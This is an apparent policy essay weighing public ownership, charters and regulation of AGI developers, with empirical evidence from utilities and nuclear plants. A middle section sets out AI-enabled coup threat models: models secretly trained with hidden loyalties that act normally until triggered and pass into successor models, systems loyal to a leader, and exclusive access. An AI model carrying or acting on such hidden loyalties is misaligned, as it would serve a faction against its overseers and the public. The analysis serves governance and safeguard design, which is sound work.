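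Shleifer and Vishny separate control over a firm's decisions from the right to its profits. When a politician has control, a regulated private firm may spend more on political favours than a state-owned one. Suppose a firm could earn $100 million before doing any favours. If the state owns it, public money pays for the favours, and the politician has to overcome the treasury's objections. If investors own it but the politician controls its decisions, the politician can make the investors pay for the first $100 million of favours.

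This is a problem for anyone who sees a charter or utility regulation as a moderate alternative to public ownership. But politicians could use the same power to make investors pay for safety work that a treasury would refuse to fund. Shleifer and Vishny leave this possibility out of their model because they assume that what the politician wants has no value to society as a whole.

Giving managers control reduces the favours but raises subsidies, because the politician then has to buy the managers' cooperation. If managers and politicians could bribe each other freely, they would always reach the same bargain, so neither ownership nor control would affect the firm's decisions.

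Subsidies can also make a firm careless. The economist János Kornai described firms that expect the state to cover their losses as having a soft budget constraint. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $10 billion, and a $300 million precaution would make it 5 percentage points less likely. The precaution reduces the developer's expected loss by $500 million, which is more than it costs. If the developer expects the government to cover 80% of the loss, the reduction is worth only $100 million to it, and it has no financial reason to take the precaution. However, a developer that does not fear bankruptcy is under less pressure to rush out a product.

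According to Shleifer and Vishny, governments most often nationalise firms that are losing money, because a firm that is worthless to its shareholders can still win votes for a politician. Schneier and Sanders's plan to take over failing AI companies would therefore need some protection against politicians who want to preserve jobs or data centres whether or not the work is useful.

### Promises that outlast a government

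A charter is also a promise by the government, and companies will not invest unless they believe it. Suppose a telephone company spends $1 billion on a network that costs $50 million a year to run. Once the network exists, officials can force prices down until the company's revenue is barely more than $50 million a year, and it will keep operating. Investors who expect this will not fund the network.

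In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Levy and Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of regulation worked well enough if something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. In some countries, only inflexible rules were credible, and public ownership was sometimes the only workable choice.

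In Britain, the restraint came partly from the company's licence, which set the rules on prices and access. In *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) explain that several agencies had a role in changing the licence and that investors could rely on the courts to uphold contracts. Formal protections may not be enough elsewhere. In *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, a study of 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries, Trillas and Montoya found that a regulator's legal independence can be a misleading guide to how well it can keep a commitment.

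An AI developer might spend years building the safeguards its charter required, and then a new administration could drop the requirement and let a rival release a system without them. Fear of this would discourage developers from investing in safeguards. But a charter whose tests nobody could change would also be dangerous. A better charter would allow the tests to be revised, but fix who can revise them, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal.

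### The case against government control

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues that government ownership of AI would replace competition with political favouritism. Most of the essay concerns ownership and equity stakes, but he also criticises licensing and utility regulation. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a utility commission comes to identify the public interest with the companies it relies on to provide the service. Kahn later headed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares, and concluded that it was so captured that the government should abolish it.

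Thierer's argument about innovation fits Hart and colleagues' model, in which private managers have the stronger incentive to improve quality. But in that model they also have the stronger incentive to cut costs at the expense of quality, which Thierer says little about. Kahn's warning is a more direct challenge to charters. A commission that depended on two or three developers might overlook a fault because it could not risk closing any of them. In that case, a charter would fail on safety because the companies had too much influence over the government.

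His fear of political favouritism fits Shleifer and Vishny's model. He suggests broad taxes and general regulations instead. These also give officials power, but a rule that treats every company alike leaves them less room to reward friends. Levy and Spiller's findings support limiting officials' discretion. They count against Jayapal's plan to have Congress vote on the largest companies individually, but much less against a charter whose fixed conditions a court could review.

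Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, give critics further support. In their model, self-regulation becomes more efficient relative to government regulation as populism and political polarisation increase. However, this is a general model of who should write an industry's rules, and it was not built for a product that could cause a catastrophe.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026) attacks proposals for the government to take shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% public stake, and President Trump has been sympathetic to public stakes. The institute argues that a government that shares in profits will inevitably direct the companies. It thinks the greatest danger is that AI will become "aligned with political power".

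Shleifer and Vishny's model supports only part of this. A public stake makes favours more expensive for politicians who already control a firm, because the treasury bears more of the cost. If managers have control, a stake that carries only a right to profits makes no difference in the basic model.

The institute's argument gets more support from a later version of the model, where voters object to subsidies for owners who are already rich. Suppose they object whenever the owners earn more than $70 million. A private company that makes $100 million cannot get a subsidy, so politicians have nothing to trade for favours. If the government takes half the profits, the owners earn $50 million, so voters accept a subsidy and politicians can trade it for favours. Special voting rights are a more obvious danger. Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its "golden share" in U.S. Steel to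 stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

Shareholders can also redirect a developer, which neither critic adequately addresses. A mission statement is an incomplete contract, and whoever controls the board decides what it means in unforeseen situations. Hart and colleagues point out that separating owners from managers does not prevent excessive cost-cutting, because the two groups can share the savings and ignore the harm to everyone else. Shareholders' aims may be easier to predict than politicians', since most want profit, but that helps little if the profitable choice is unsafe. The comparison therefore has to be between politicians' influence and investors' influence, because someone has to interpret the mission under any arrangement.

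### What theory leaves open

In the worked example, public ownership becomes the better choice once each dollar saved reduces safety by more than about 63 cents' worth. The models provide no way to estimate this figure for an AI developer. They also treat a small, certain loss and a tiny chance of an enormous one as equally bad if the average loss is the same, though many people would pay extra to avoid an irreversible catastrophe.

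Hart and colleagues' basic case for public ownership depends on a government that wants safety and can see when a change threatens it. They accept that politicians may instead sell public assets cheaply for bribes, which leads to too much privatisation, or keep services public to reward supporters, which leads to too little. Which problem is worse will vary between countries, and perhaps between administrations.

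None of these models includes a race with a foreign developer. A public manager in Hart and colleagues' model has little reason to make dangerous cuts, because the government has to approve them. But a government afraid of losing to China might order those cuts itself.

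## The danger of concentrating power in one government-backed developer

A government that gives an improper order, such as to take a dangerous shortcut or attack its opponents, still needs people to carry it out, and some may refuse. The most serious objection to political control is that AGI could remove this obstacle. A leader who commanded the only frontier developer could use its systems in place of officials, soldiers and the developer's own staff.

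Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs the help of 500 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing the plan. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently. In reality, one person's refusal can lead others to refuse, and fear can stop anyone from refusing.

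The same change would affect ordinary government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* follows the sociologist Max Weber in treating civil servants' partial independence as a basic feature of the modern state. America's checks and balances date from a time when a president had to work through such people, and AI might leave fewer of them to resist unlawful or unpopular orders. But officials can also obstruct lawful policies, which does not protect against tyranny, and the institute sees significant benefits in a president who can carry out a policy agenda more effectively.

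### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power: systems loyal to one person, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The group might be a company's executives, but it might also be a head of state or military officers.

A head of state could openly demand loyal AI systems and defend them as an extension of the normal chain of command. A developer could build military systems that always obey the president, even when an order is illegal and a soldier could refuse it. These systems would have to be widespread in the armed forces or the police to be useful in a coup, so legislators would have some time to notice and object. If they failed and a coup followed, the resulting regime could be unusually durable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out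 that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human supporters, who can always waver.

A few people could give a model a hidden loyalty by secretly training it to behave normally until it has a chance to help them, and legislators would see no sign of it. If the developer then used that model to build its successors, the loyalty could spread to them too. A government might put these systems into its army without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis.

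A few people with exclusive access to a much better model than everyone else's could use it for planning, hacking or weapons design before anyone could respond, even if the model had no special loyalty to them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that a recent executive order gives at least some parts of the US government up to 30 days' privileged access to frontier models before other trusted partners receive them. A month's lead would matter more if AI progress accelerated. In a single national project, the lead could last indefinitely, because the project would not have to release its best model to anyone.

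### What a charter would add

| | Private monopoly | Several chartered firms | Centralised project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems loyal to a leader | Executives have no army, so the government would have to adopt the systems | Officials could demand loyalty in exchange for approval, but every firm would know of the demand | The leader could order them from subordinates |
| Hidden loyalties | A small team could plant them, and outsiders might have no right to look | A small team could still plant them, but inspectors might find them | A small team could plant them behind official secrecy |
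| Exclusive access | Executives have it until they release the model | Each firm has it for its own models, and government testers see them all | The leader has it, with no domestic rival to catch up |

A private monopoly therefore does not protect against hidden loyalties, and a charter with competent inspectors would probably reduce that risk. But a charter also makes open loyalty easier to obtain, because officials can withhold something the company needs. The centralised project is the worst case because it joins the developer to the armed forces. While the two are separate, the company can refuse improper government requests, and the government can prosecute the company if its executives plot against the state.

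Charters could also create exclusive access by accident. If the emergency shutdowns in Jayapal's framework did not apply to military systems, a president could have federal inspectors shut down every commercial model while the armed forces kept theirs. Requiring a judge to confirm each shutdown within days would make this harder without delaying the response to a real emergency.

Supporters of licensing recognised early that officials could misuse it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards and reporting rules for the most capable models, and possibly licences to deploy or even develop them. The group included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They warned of abuse by "narrow political interests, as well as corrupt or authoritarian regimes", and raised but did not settle the questions of where the regulator should sit, what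 checks it would need and how little power would be enough.

Anderljung and colleagues also worried that licensing could concentrate too much power in the companies that obtained licences, and that regulators who relied on those companies for expertise could end up favouring them. They proposed intervention against abuses of market dominance and government support for wide access to low-risk systems. The 2023 warning was mostly about officials who could block a model, but a centralised project would also let officials use it.

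Having several developers does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several does not settle how much power would concentrate even with several. If one company pulled far ahead, its executives would have much the same exclusive access to the most capable AI as the head of a national project.

### A board with a veto

Concentrated power does not always lead to a coup. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, anyone who predicts a catastrophe from it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. One way to find out whether they would fail is to ask who could switch off each safeguard. *liberty by design up to speed version* sets a demanding standard by assuming that the country will one day elect a would-be tyrant and calling for institutions that would survive it.

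Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes detailed safeguards for an American project. She takes no position on whether the government should start one, and she leaves the general danger of concentrated power outside her scope. Asking whether her safeguards would withstand a hostile president therefore holds them to a harder test than the one she set.

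Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority from an act of Congress. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee responsible for nuclear policy, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Today's Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no veto either. The Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but can reject them.

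Hastings-Woodhouse would use that board's method of appointment. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Her board would need a supermajority for decisions that might be irreversible, such as deploying a new model inside the project. If that meant four votes out of five, one party's members could not approve such a decision alone.

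A president could leave board seats empty, but under a strict law this would not get a model approved. Her plan requires the board's vote before a model can pass certain checkpoints, so a board with too few members to vote would stop the project. Dismissals are a greater danger, because she does not say whether members would be protected from removal. If they were not, the Senate would still have to confirm their replacements, so the safeguard would depend on senators willing to reject them.

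Congress might not get to design the project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to reserve the necessary computing power for one project. That would effectively ban rivals. It is unclear whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts, but a project that began this way would have no binding board unless Congress added one later.

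Even a secure board would leave a large gap, because it would decide only whether a model was technically safe, not how the government used it. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board this way to keep it from becoming too powerful, though she admits that the two questions overlap. The board would have to approve connecting a model to a new system, but a model that reliably identified the president's critics could pass a technical safety review. Some other body, such as a court or a bipartisan committee, would have to approve uses in policing, surveillance and war.

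Her rules for emergency halts have a similar limit. Any technical employee could stop a training run, and so could the president, but training could resume only after the staff had satisfied the board that it was safe. This sensibly keeps any one person from restarting the work, but a halt in training does not prevent anyone from using a finished model. For an attempted coup inside the project, her plan mentions emergency shutdowns or military intervention. That might work against disloyal staff, but probably not against the president, who commands the military.

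### Auditors and whistleblowers

Every safeguard so far depends on somebody outside the leader's circle knowing what is happening. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, selected people in the executive branch and two internal teams that audit the project and monitor its risks. She suggests modeling the system for urgent warnings on CRITIC, which the government uses to send the president intelligence about imminent threats. CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. In the version she describes, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. The NSA is part of the executive branch, so a president might be able to block a warning about the president. Also sending each report to congressional leaders of both parties would make this much harder.

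Outside auditors already exist. If the project took the form of a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it and demand records. The Secretary of Defense would report the findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. In an AGI project, officials could apply that exception to almost everything of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is harder for a president to control. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has the technical expertise, and suggests a special inspector general for the project. Congress should give this inspector a fixed term and a duty to report directly to Congress.

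Independent testers such as METR, a research organisation that OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned to evaluate their models, could supply expertise. But a secret project could exclude them by refusing them security clearances.

The remaining check is the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that resolves disputes, because some existing channels only record them. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. A representative could speak for the employee, who would stay anonymous and could appeal. She would draw the panel from the project's audit team, so whoever appointed that team would have some control over the outcome.

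Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. The federal Office of Special Counsel describes the use of dissent channels as "untested" under whistleblower law. Government contractors have protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an employee who suspects a hidden loyalty may have only a few odd results as evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

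Better protection could matter a great deal once few people remain. In the earlier example with 20 participants, raising each person's chance of exposing the plan from 1% to 5% cuts the chance that it stays secret from 82% to about 36%. But the protection works only as well as courts enforce it, and it does nothing if AI systems have replaced the people who would have objected.

### Rules for the models and access to them

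80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that developers publish detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, including what the models should refuse to do. One rule could forbid a model from helping anyone, including the project's leaders, seize power illegally. Outsiders could then compare the public model's behaviour with the published text.

The project's leaders could get round the rule by using a different version of the model. Companies keep "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction, and 80,000 Hours wants restrictions on who can use them and monitoring of what they do. A government project would probably also have military versions with secret rules. The safeguard would work against a hostile leader only if someone the leader could not dismiss saw the rules for those versions and the records of their use.

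Commanders could fairly object to models that refuse orders, because a model could mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one. That risk is a reason to define the forbidden acts narrowly and let a court settle disputes, but letting the president waive the rule would defeat its purpose.

80,000 Hours also proposes sharing powerful capabilities among several groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. Congress, the courts and the inspectors could all have models as good as the president's. A central project could also do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then pass its models to several companies to adapt and sell. But the project's leaders could end either arrangement by withholding the next model, and a hidden loyalty built into a model during the first stage could reach every recipient. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that sharing also gives more people the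 chance to misuse a dangerous system.

### Control by several countries

Every domestic safeguard depends on institutions that the same government might weaken. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* therefore favours shared control by several countries, each of which would fear losing power to the others. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

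Suppose each leader has a 10% chance of wanting unlimited power. A project under one leader carries that 10% risk. If five countries have equal votes and their leaders' aims are independent, the chance that at least three of the leaders want unlimited power is about 0.9%. The figure would be higher if authoritarian politics spread from one country to another. The protection would largely disappear if one country held more than half the votes. That could happen, because Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favors fixed voting shares over one vote per country.

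A host country could also ignore a vote and seize the data centres on its soil, so the other members' power to shut those centres down may matter more to them than their votes. Forethought still expects an international project to carry a greater risk of concentrated and abused power than regulated private companies would.

*AGI and World Government* nevertheless prefers a government-led project to a private one, arguing that the first AGI project may turn into a world government. If that is right, choosing who controls the project also means choosing who governs, and a company's shareholders have a weak claim to govern. The note proposes a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary agreement, with permanent arrangements to follow. But the members would need some way to enforce the end date against a project that might by then be more powerful than any of them.

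## Safety and environmental records of public and private firms

Governments already have to enforce rules against government-owned organisations, though on a much smaller scale than an AGI project would require. In the United States, public power plants, hospitals and water systems must obey the same environmental laws as private ones. Researchers can therefore compare public and private operators that do similar work under the same rules at the same time.

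### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public and private facilities under two federal laws. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 89% of the utilities.

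A plant or hospital is in "general noncompliance" if it breaks any air-quality rule, including a procedural one. It is a "high-priority violator" if it fails, often persistently, to meet core obligations such as pollution limits. A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or it does not treat the water as required. It commits a monitoring violation if it tests too rarely, reports late or does not give customers required information.

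Konisky and Teodoro controlled for the state, the year, each facility's recent violations and penalties, and local income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up. For air, they also controlled for recent inspections, whether the facility was a major polluter, and whether it was a plant or a hospital. For water, they also controlled for the utility's size, its water source, whether it bought water from a wholesaler, and its approximate age.

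| Outcome | Extra at a public facility | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| General noncompliance (air) | 1 percentage point | 9% |
| High-priority violator (air) | 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Health violations (water) | 0.02 a year | 14% |
| Monitoring violations (water) | 0.18 a year | 29% |

All four differences are statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to every type of facility that reports to the federal government, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer significant.

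The percentages for water understate the gap in the model because they divide the increase for a typical Colorado utility by the national average, which is higher. The model's coefficient for health violations is 0.48, and *e*^0.48 is about 1.6, so a public utility has about 1.6 times as many health violations as a similar private one. But violations are rare, and an extra 0.02 a year means one more every 50 years.

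### Why regulators punish public bodies less

Konisky and Teodoro argue that public utilities find it harder than private ones to obey the rules and have less to lose by breaking them. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges or find the money elsewhere. A public utility also has no shareholders to lose and faces little risk of closure.

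Regulators have their own reasons to go easy on public agencies. Fining a public hospital takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. A regulator may also depend on an agency for an essential service, or its staff may see the agency's managers as fellow public servants. Public agencies also have political allies who can overturn a penalty. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of administrative and court battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won a legislative exemption.

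Small differences in enforcement can change behaviour. Suppose a filter costs $2.2 million and the fine for not having one is $10 million. A private firm with a 25% chance of being fined expects to lose $2.5 million, so it buys the filter. A public body with a 20% chance expects to lose $2 million, so on cost alone it does not. These numbers are illustrative, but the relative gap between the two chances matches what Konisky and Teodoro found: among power plants and hospitals that had broken air pollution rules, public ones were about 20% less likely to be fined.

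The rest of the evidence on enforcement is weak. Public plants and hospitals were only about 1% less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were about 3% less likely to face formal action. Neither result is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still count the water result in their favour because their data cover almost every relevant utility. But the difference could still be due to chance, since the same regulators could have made somewhat different decisions in another four years.

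Lighter fines for a public hospital may also make sense if a fine would leave it with less money to fix the fault. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky as finding "pretty good evidence" that public facilities break the rules more often than private ones, but also reports his warning against simplistic conclusions.

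### Other studies of drinking water

Several researchers have asked the same question about larger numbers of water systems. In *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, Wallsten and Kosec (2008) used data on every American community water system from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that ownership does not generally affect compliance. Konisky and Teodoro dispute this because Wallsten and Kosec's results include several differences between public and private systems.

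An earlier version, Kosec and Wallsten's *Public or Private Drinking Water?* (2005), reports that public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed contaminant limits and private systems somewhat more likely to break monitoring rules, after controlling for water source, location, county income, urbanisation and year. Both results reversed for systems serving more than 100,000 people.

That reversal would matter for AGI, since any public developer would be a very large organisation, but later studies do not support it. *National trends in drinking water quality violations* (Allaire, Wu and Lall, 2018) followed 17,900 water systems, each serving more than 500 people, from 1982 to 2015. After controlling for water source, size, local income, housing density, ethnic make-up, state and year, it found that private systems were 1 percentage point less likely than public ones to have a health violation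 in a given year. The average likelihood was 8%. Large private systems did especially well.

Allaire and colleagues suggest that large private companies are careful because they have a lot to lose from lawsuits or a takeover by the city, but they did not test this explanation. Supporters of charters hope that the threat of revocation would work similarly.

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024), a report to Congress, provides the most recent national figures, covering 49,738 systems in 2021. About 6% of both private and local-government systems had a health violation. After the agency adjusted for size and water source, the odds of a violation for private systems were 0.834 times those for local-government systems. If a local-government system had a 6% chance of a violation, a similar private system would have about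 a 5.1% chance.

In EPA's model, ownership, system size and water source together explained only about 2% of the variation in health violations. The odds of a health violation were about 60% lower for systems serving more than 100,000 people than for the smallest systems, and about half as high for systems using groundwater as for those using rivers and lakes. Systems owned by Native American tribes had nearly three times the odds of systems owned by local governments, although both are public. That difference was larger than the one between local-government and private systems.

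Wallsten and Kosec's result about competition may be more useful than their result about ownership. Water systems rarely compete for customers, but regulators and residents can compare neighbouring systems, and Wallsten and Kosec found fewer violations where there was more scope for such comparison. Regulators could compare several chartered AGI developers with each other, but a centralised project would have no domestic counterpart.

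### Skipped tests and other explanations

Water systems take most of their own samples, so a system that skips a test may never discover a health violation. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) examines this possibility with data on 317,587 systems from 1988 to 2017. It controls for size, water source, type of system, year and location.

In the version of the analysis with the most state-level controls, public systems had about 0.005 more contaminant violations a year than private ones. Private systems had about 0.09 more monitoring violations a year, a difference almost 20 times as large. Many private systems never submitted a required sample.

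Missing a sample is cheaper than fixing contaminated water, and regulators treat missed samples less severely. State agencies issued administrative orders for about 9% of contaminant violations but 4% of monitoring violations. A private operator that suspected a problem could therefore save money by not testing for it. For this reason, *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* does not conclude that public water is less safe.

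Differences in testing can distort comparisons of violation records. Suppose 5% of public water systems and 5% of private ones have contaminated water. If the public systems complete 95% of their tests and the private ones complete 80%, violations will be recorded at 4.75% of public systems and 4% of private ones. The recorded violation rate will be almost 20% higher for public systems, even though contamination is equally common in both groups.

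However, skipped tests do not explain Konisky and Teodoro's results, because the public utilities they studied had more monitoring violations than the private ones, as well as more health violations. The two studies' results probably differ because of their samples. Konisky and Teodoro covered utilities serving at least 10,000 people, while the 2020 study includes restaurants and petrol stations with their own water supplies. Its main results hold for community systems alone, but most of those are small too.

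The monitoring records are also poor. Allaire and colleagues excluded monitoring violations because states reported only 9% to 23% of them to the national database. They estimate that 26% to 38% of health violations were also missing or wrongly recorded. The true gap between public and private systems is larger than the recorded one if states are more lenient with public systems, but smaller if private systems hide more violations.

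Changes in the rules also affect the records. Allaire and colleagues found that recorded health violations more than doubled between 1982 and 2015, partly because the number of regulated contaminants grew from 22 to 91. In *Water Works*, which uses pollution readings instead of violations, the share of readings above current health standards fell by half between 2003 and 2019. Comparing public and private systems in the same year avoids most of this problem, unless a new rule is harder for one group to meet.

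The age of equipment is another possible cause, and these studies measure it badly or not at all. For water systems, Konisky and Teodoro could tell only whether a system first appeared in EPA's records after 1981. Their air models have no measure of a power plant's age or fuel, so an old coal plant may count as similar to a new gas plant if both are major polluters. Controlling for each plant's violations in the previous year removes part of this difference, but probably not all.

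Some water systems may be labeled with the wrong type of owner in EPA's data. In *Private Water Utilities*, the Government Accountability Office recommended that EPA define its ownership categories and correct the data where necessary. Random labeling errors would make the difference between public and private systems look smaller than it is. If one in ten systems in each group belonged in the other, for example, a true gap of 1 percentage point would appear as 0.8.

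Money and politics could also matter more than ownership. *Water Works* finds that federal loans to water systems reduce pollution and lower death rates among older Americans. *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure* finds that when local officials in California face weak accountability, investment goes to the wrong water systems. Both findings fit Konisky and Teodoro's view that public managers struggle to get money for compliance. They also suggest that a public developer with a secure safety budget could avoid part of the problem.

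### State-owned companies in other countries

Evidence from other countries is more favorable to public ownership. The published version of *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2020) covers listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. It finds that companies in which the state owns shares respond more to environmental issues. They also do more on social issues, but their corporate governance is no better.

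Hsu and colleagues found that state-owned companies improved their environmental performance more than other companies did around the Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 international agreement on climate change. Comparing changes over time reduces the risk that the result reflects other differences between the companies, such as industry. The effect came from shares held directly by the company's own government, not from those held by foreign governments or sovereign wealth funds.

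This is better evidence that ownership itself matters, but it also raises a problem for supporters of public AI. If state-owned companies responded because their governments cared about the accord, they might respond just as readily to a government that wanted more weapons. Engagement with environmental issues is also a less precise measure than a record of violations.

In a study of Chinese provinces published in *Administration & Society*, Liang and Langbein found that sulphur dioxide emissions were lower where state-owned companies were more dominant, but the effect was significant only in provinces with few corruption investigations. That condition is hard to interpret because few investigations could mean either little corruption or little effort to find it.

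Hsu and colleagues found a stronger effect in countries with weak environmental regulation, which may explain why their results differ from those in the United States. A state owner can make a company do more than a weak law requires, but when the law already sets detailed standards, private firms have to meet them too, and public ownership can weaken enforcement. If so, the case for a public AGI developer would be stronger before strict AI safety rules are in force than after.

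This reading also fits Hart and colleagues' model of incomplete contracts. The American studies do not test that model, because they count only violations of written rules. A private developer could have fewer recorded violations than a public laboratory and still neglect hazards that no rule covers.

### Ownership and regulation are separate

The American studies compare the records of public and private operators that were already under the same laws, so they do not measure how much safer regulation makes a private firm. They are most relevant to public laboratories, such as those Schneier and Sanders want to create from failed AI companies, and to a centralised project owned by the government, whereas most charter proposals would leave the developer in private hands.

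The results on enforcement are a warning for those plans, because a safety regulator might hesitate to fine a national laboratory or shut it down, especially if the president had promised that it would beat China. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested in a 1977 essay, which Konisky and Teodoro discuss, that people who want more regulation may do better to leave daily management in private hands. They wrote that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." If they are right, a charter would bind a developer better than public ownership would.

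But a private developer could gain some of the same protection. Konisky and Teodoro expect regulators to be lenient towards agencies that provide critical services, and the armed forces could come to depend on a private company's models. Revoking the company's charter would then be almost as hard as closing a public agency. A power to replace its managers while the service continued would be a more credible threat. Allaire and colleagues think private water companies fear something similar, that cities will take them over.

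Partial government ownership creates a milder version of the problem. If the government owned half of an AI company, as Senator Sanders wants, a $100 million fine would cost private shareholders only $50 million, and the government would bear the rest through its own stake. Mixed public-private water systems nevertheless had the best record in EPA's model, with odds of a health violation about 41% lower than those of local-government systems. GAO has criticized the ownership categories, so it is risky to rely heavily on that figure.

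These records also concern frequent, mostly limited harms. Whether a developer files its reports on time or commits many small violations might not show how carefully it guards against a rare catastrophe. The table compares compliance and pollution, which are only part of safety.

| Industry | Study | Sample and years | Result for public or state ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals, US | Konisky and Teodoro | 4,111 facilities, 2000–2011 | 9% more general noncompliance and 20% more high-priority violations; about 20% less likely to be fined |
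| Water, US | Konisky and Teodoro | 4,277 larger utilities, 2010–2013 | 14% more health violations and 29% more monitoring violations |
| Water, US | Wallsten and Kosec | All community systems, 1997–2003 | Little overall difference |
| Water, US | Allaire and colleagues | 17,900 systems, 1982–2015 | Chance of a health violation 1 percentage point higher |
| Water, US | *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* | 317,587 systems, 1988–2017 | Slightly more contaminant violations, but fewer monitoring violations |
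| Water, US | EPA | 49,738 systems, 2021 | Same raw rate of health violations; about 20% higher odds for local governments than for private owners after adjustment |
| Listed companies, 44 countries | *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* | 2004–2017 | More responsive to environmental issues, especially where regulation is weak |
| Industry in Chinese provinces | Liang and Langbein | Provinces with more and less state-owned industry | Lower sulphur dioxide emissions, but only where corruption investigations were few |

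## What happened to safety when ownership changed

Comparisons of public and private plants in the same year cannot fully separate the effect of ownership from the effects of design, age and location. Those traits mostly stay the same when a plant changes owners, so researchers can learn more by comparing its safety record before and after the sale. But new technology or stricter rules might have improved the record anyway. A difference-in-differences design accounts for this by subtracting the change over the same period at similar plants that kept their owners.

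### How the comparison works

Suppose researchers count safety incidents per plant per year:

| | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that changed owners | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Plants that did not | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

The estimated effect of a sale is 0.2 fewer incidents a year (−0.4 − (−0.2)). A comparison using only data from after the sales would have shown a gap of 0.7 incidents a year, but 0.5 of that existed before the sales.

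The method assumes that without the sales, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If the first group would have improved by 0.4 anyway because it had just replaced its old pumps, the sales had no effect. Researchers can check whether the two groups had similar trends before the sales, but they cannot observe how the first group would have changed without them.

It also assumes that the sales did not affect the other plants. If those plants improved by an extra 0.1 because they copied the new owners' methods, the true effect of a sale was 0.3, not the estimated 0.2.

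### Reactors that left price regulation

State commissions traditionally let American electricity utilities charge enough to recover their costs and earn a fair return. Starting in the late 1990s, some states opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some of these companies were independent, and others were the utilities' own unregulated subsidiaries.

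Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this with a difference-in-differences design. It is the closest available comparison of utility regulation with market incentives, but it provides little evidence about public ownership because the sellers were mostly investor-owned utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, oversaw both sold and unsold reactors throughout and could shut down any it thought unsafe.

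An earlier version, in Hausman's 2013 dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors. It counts fires and "initiating events", which are unplanned shutdowns and power changes. It also counts "escalated enforcement", meaning the NRC's formal notices, fines and orders for more serious violations. Hausman chose outcomes that operators would find hard to hide. An unplanned power change, for example, shows up on the meters that record electricity sent to the grid.

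Because these events are rare, she compares proportional changes. In the example above, incidents fell to 60% of their old level at the plants that changed owners and to about 87% at the others, so the estimated effect would be a fall of about 31% (60/87 ≈ 0.69). The table gives her results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from her standard errors. A confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

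| Measure | Average per reactor per year | Effect of the sale | Effect at a given level of output |
|---|---|---|---|
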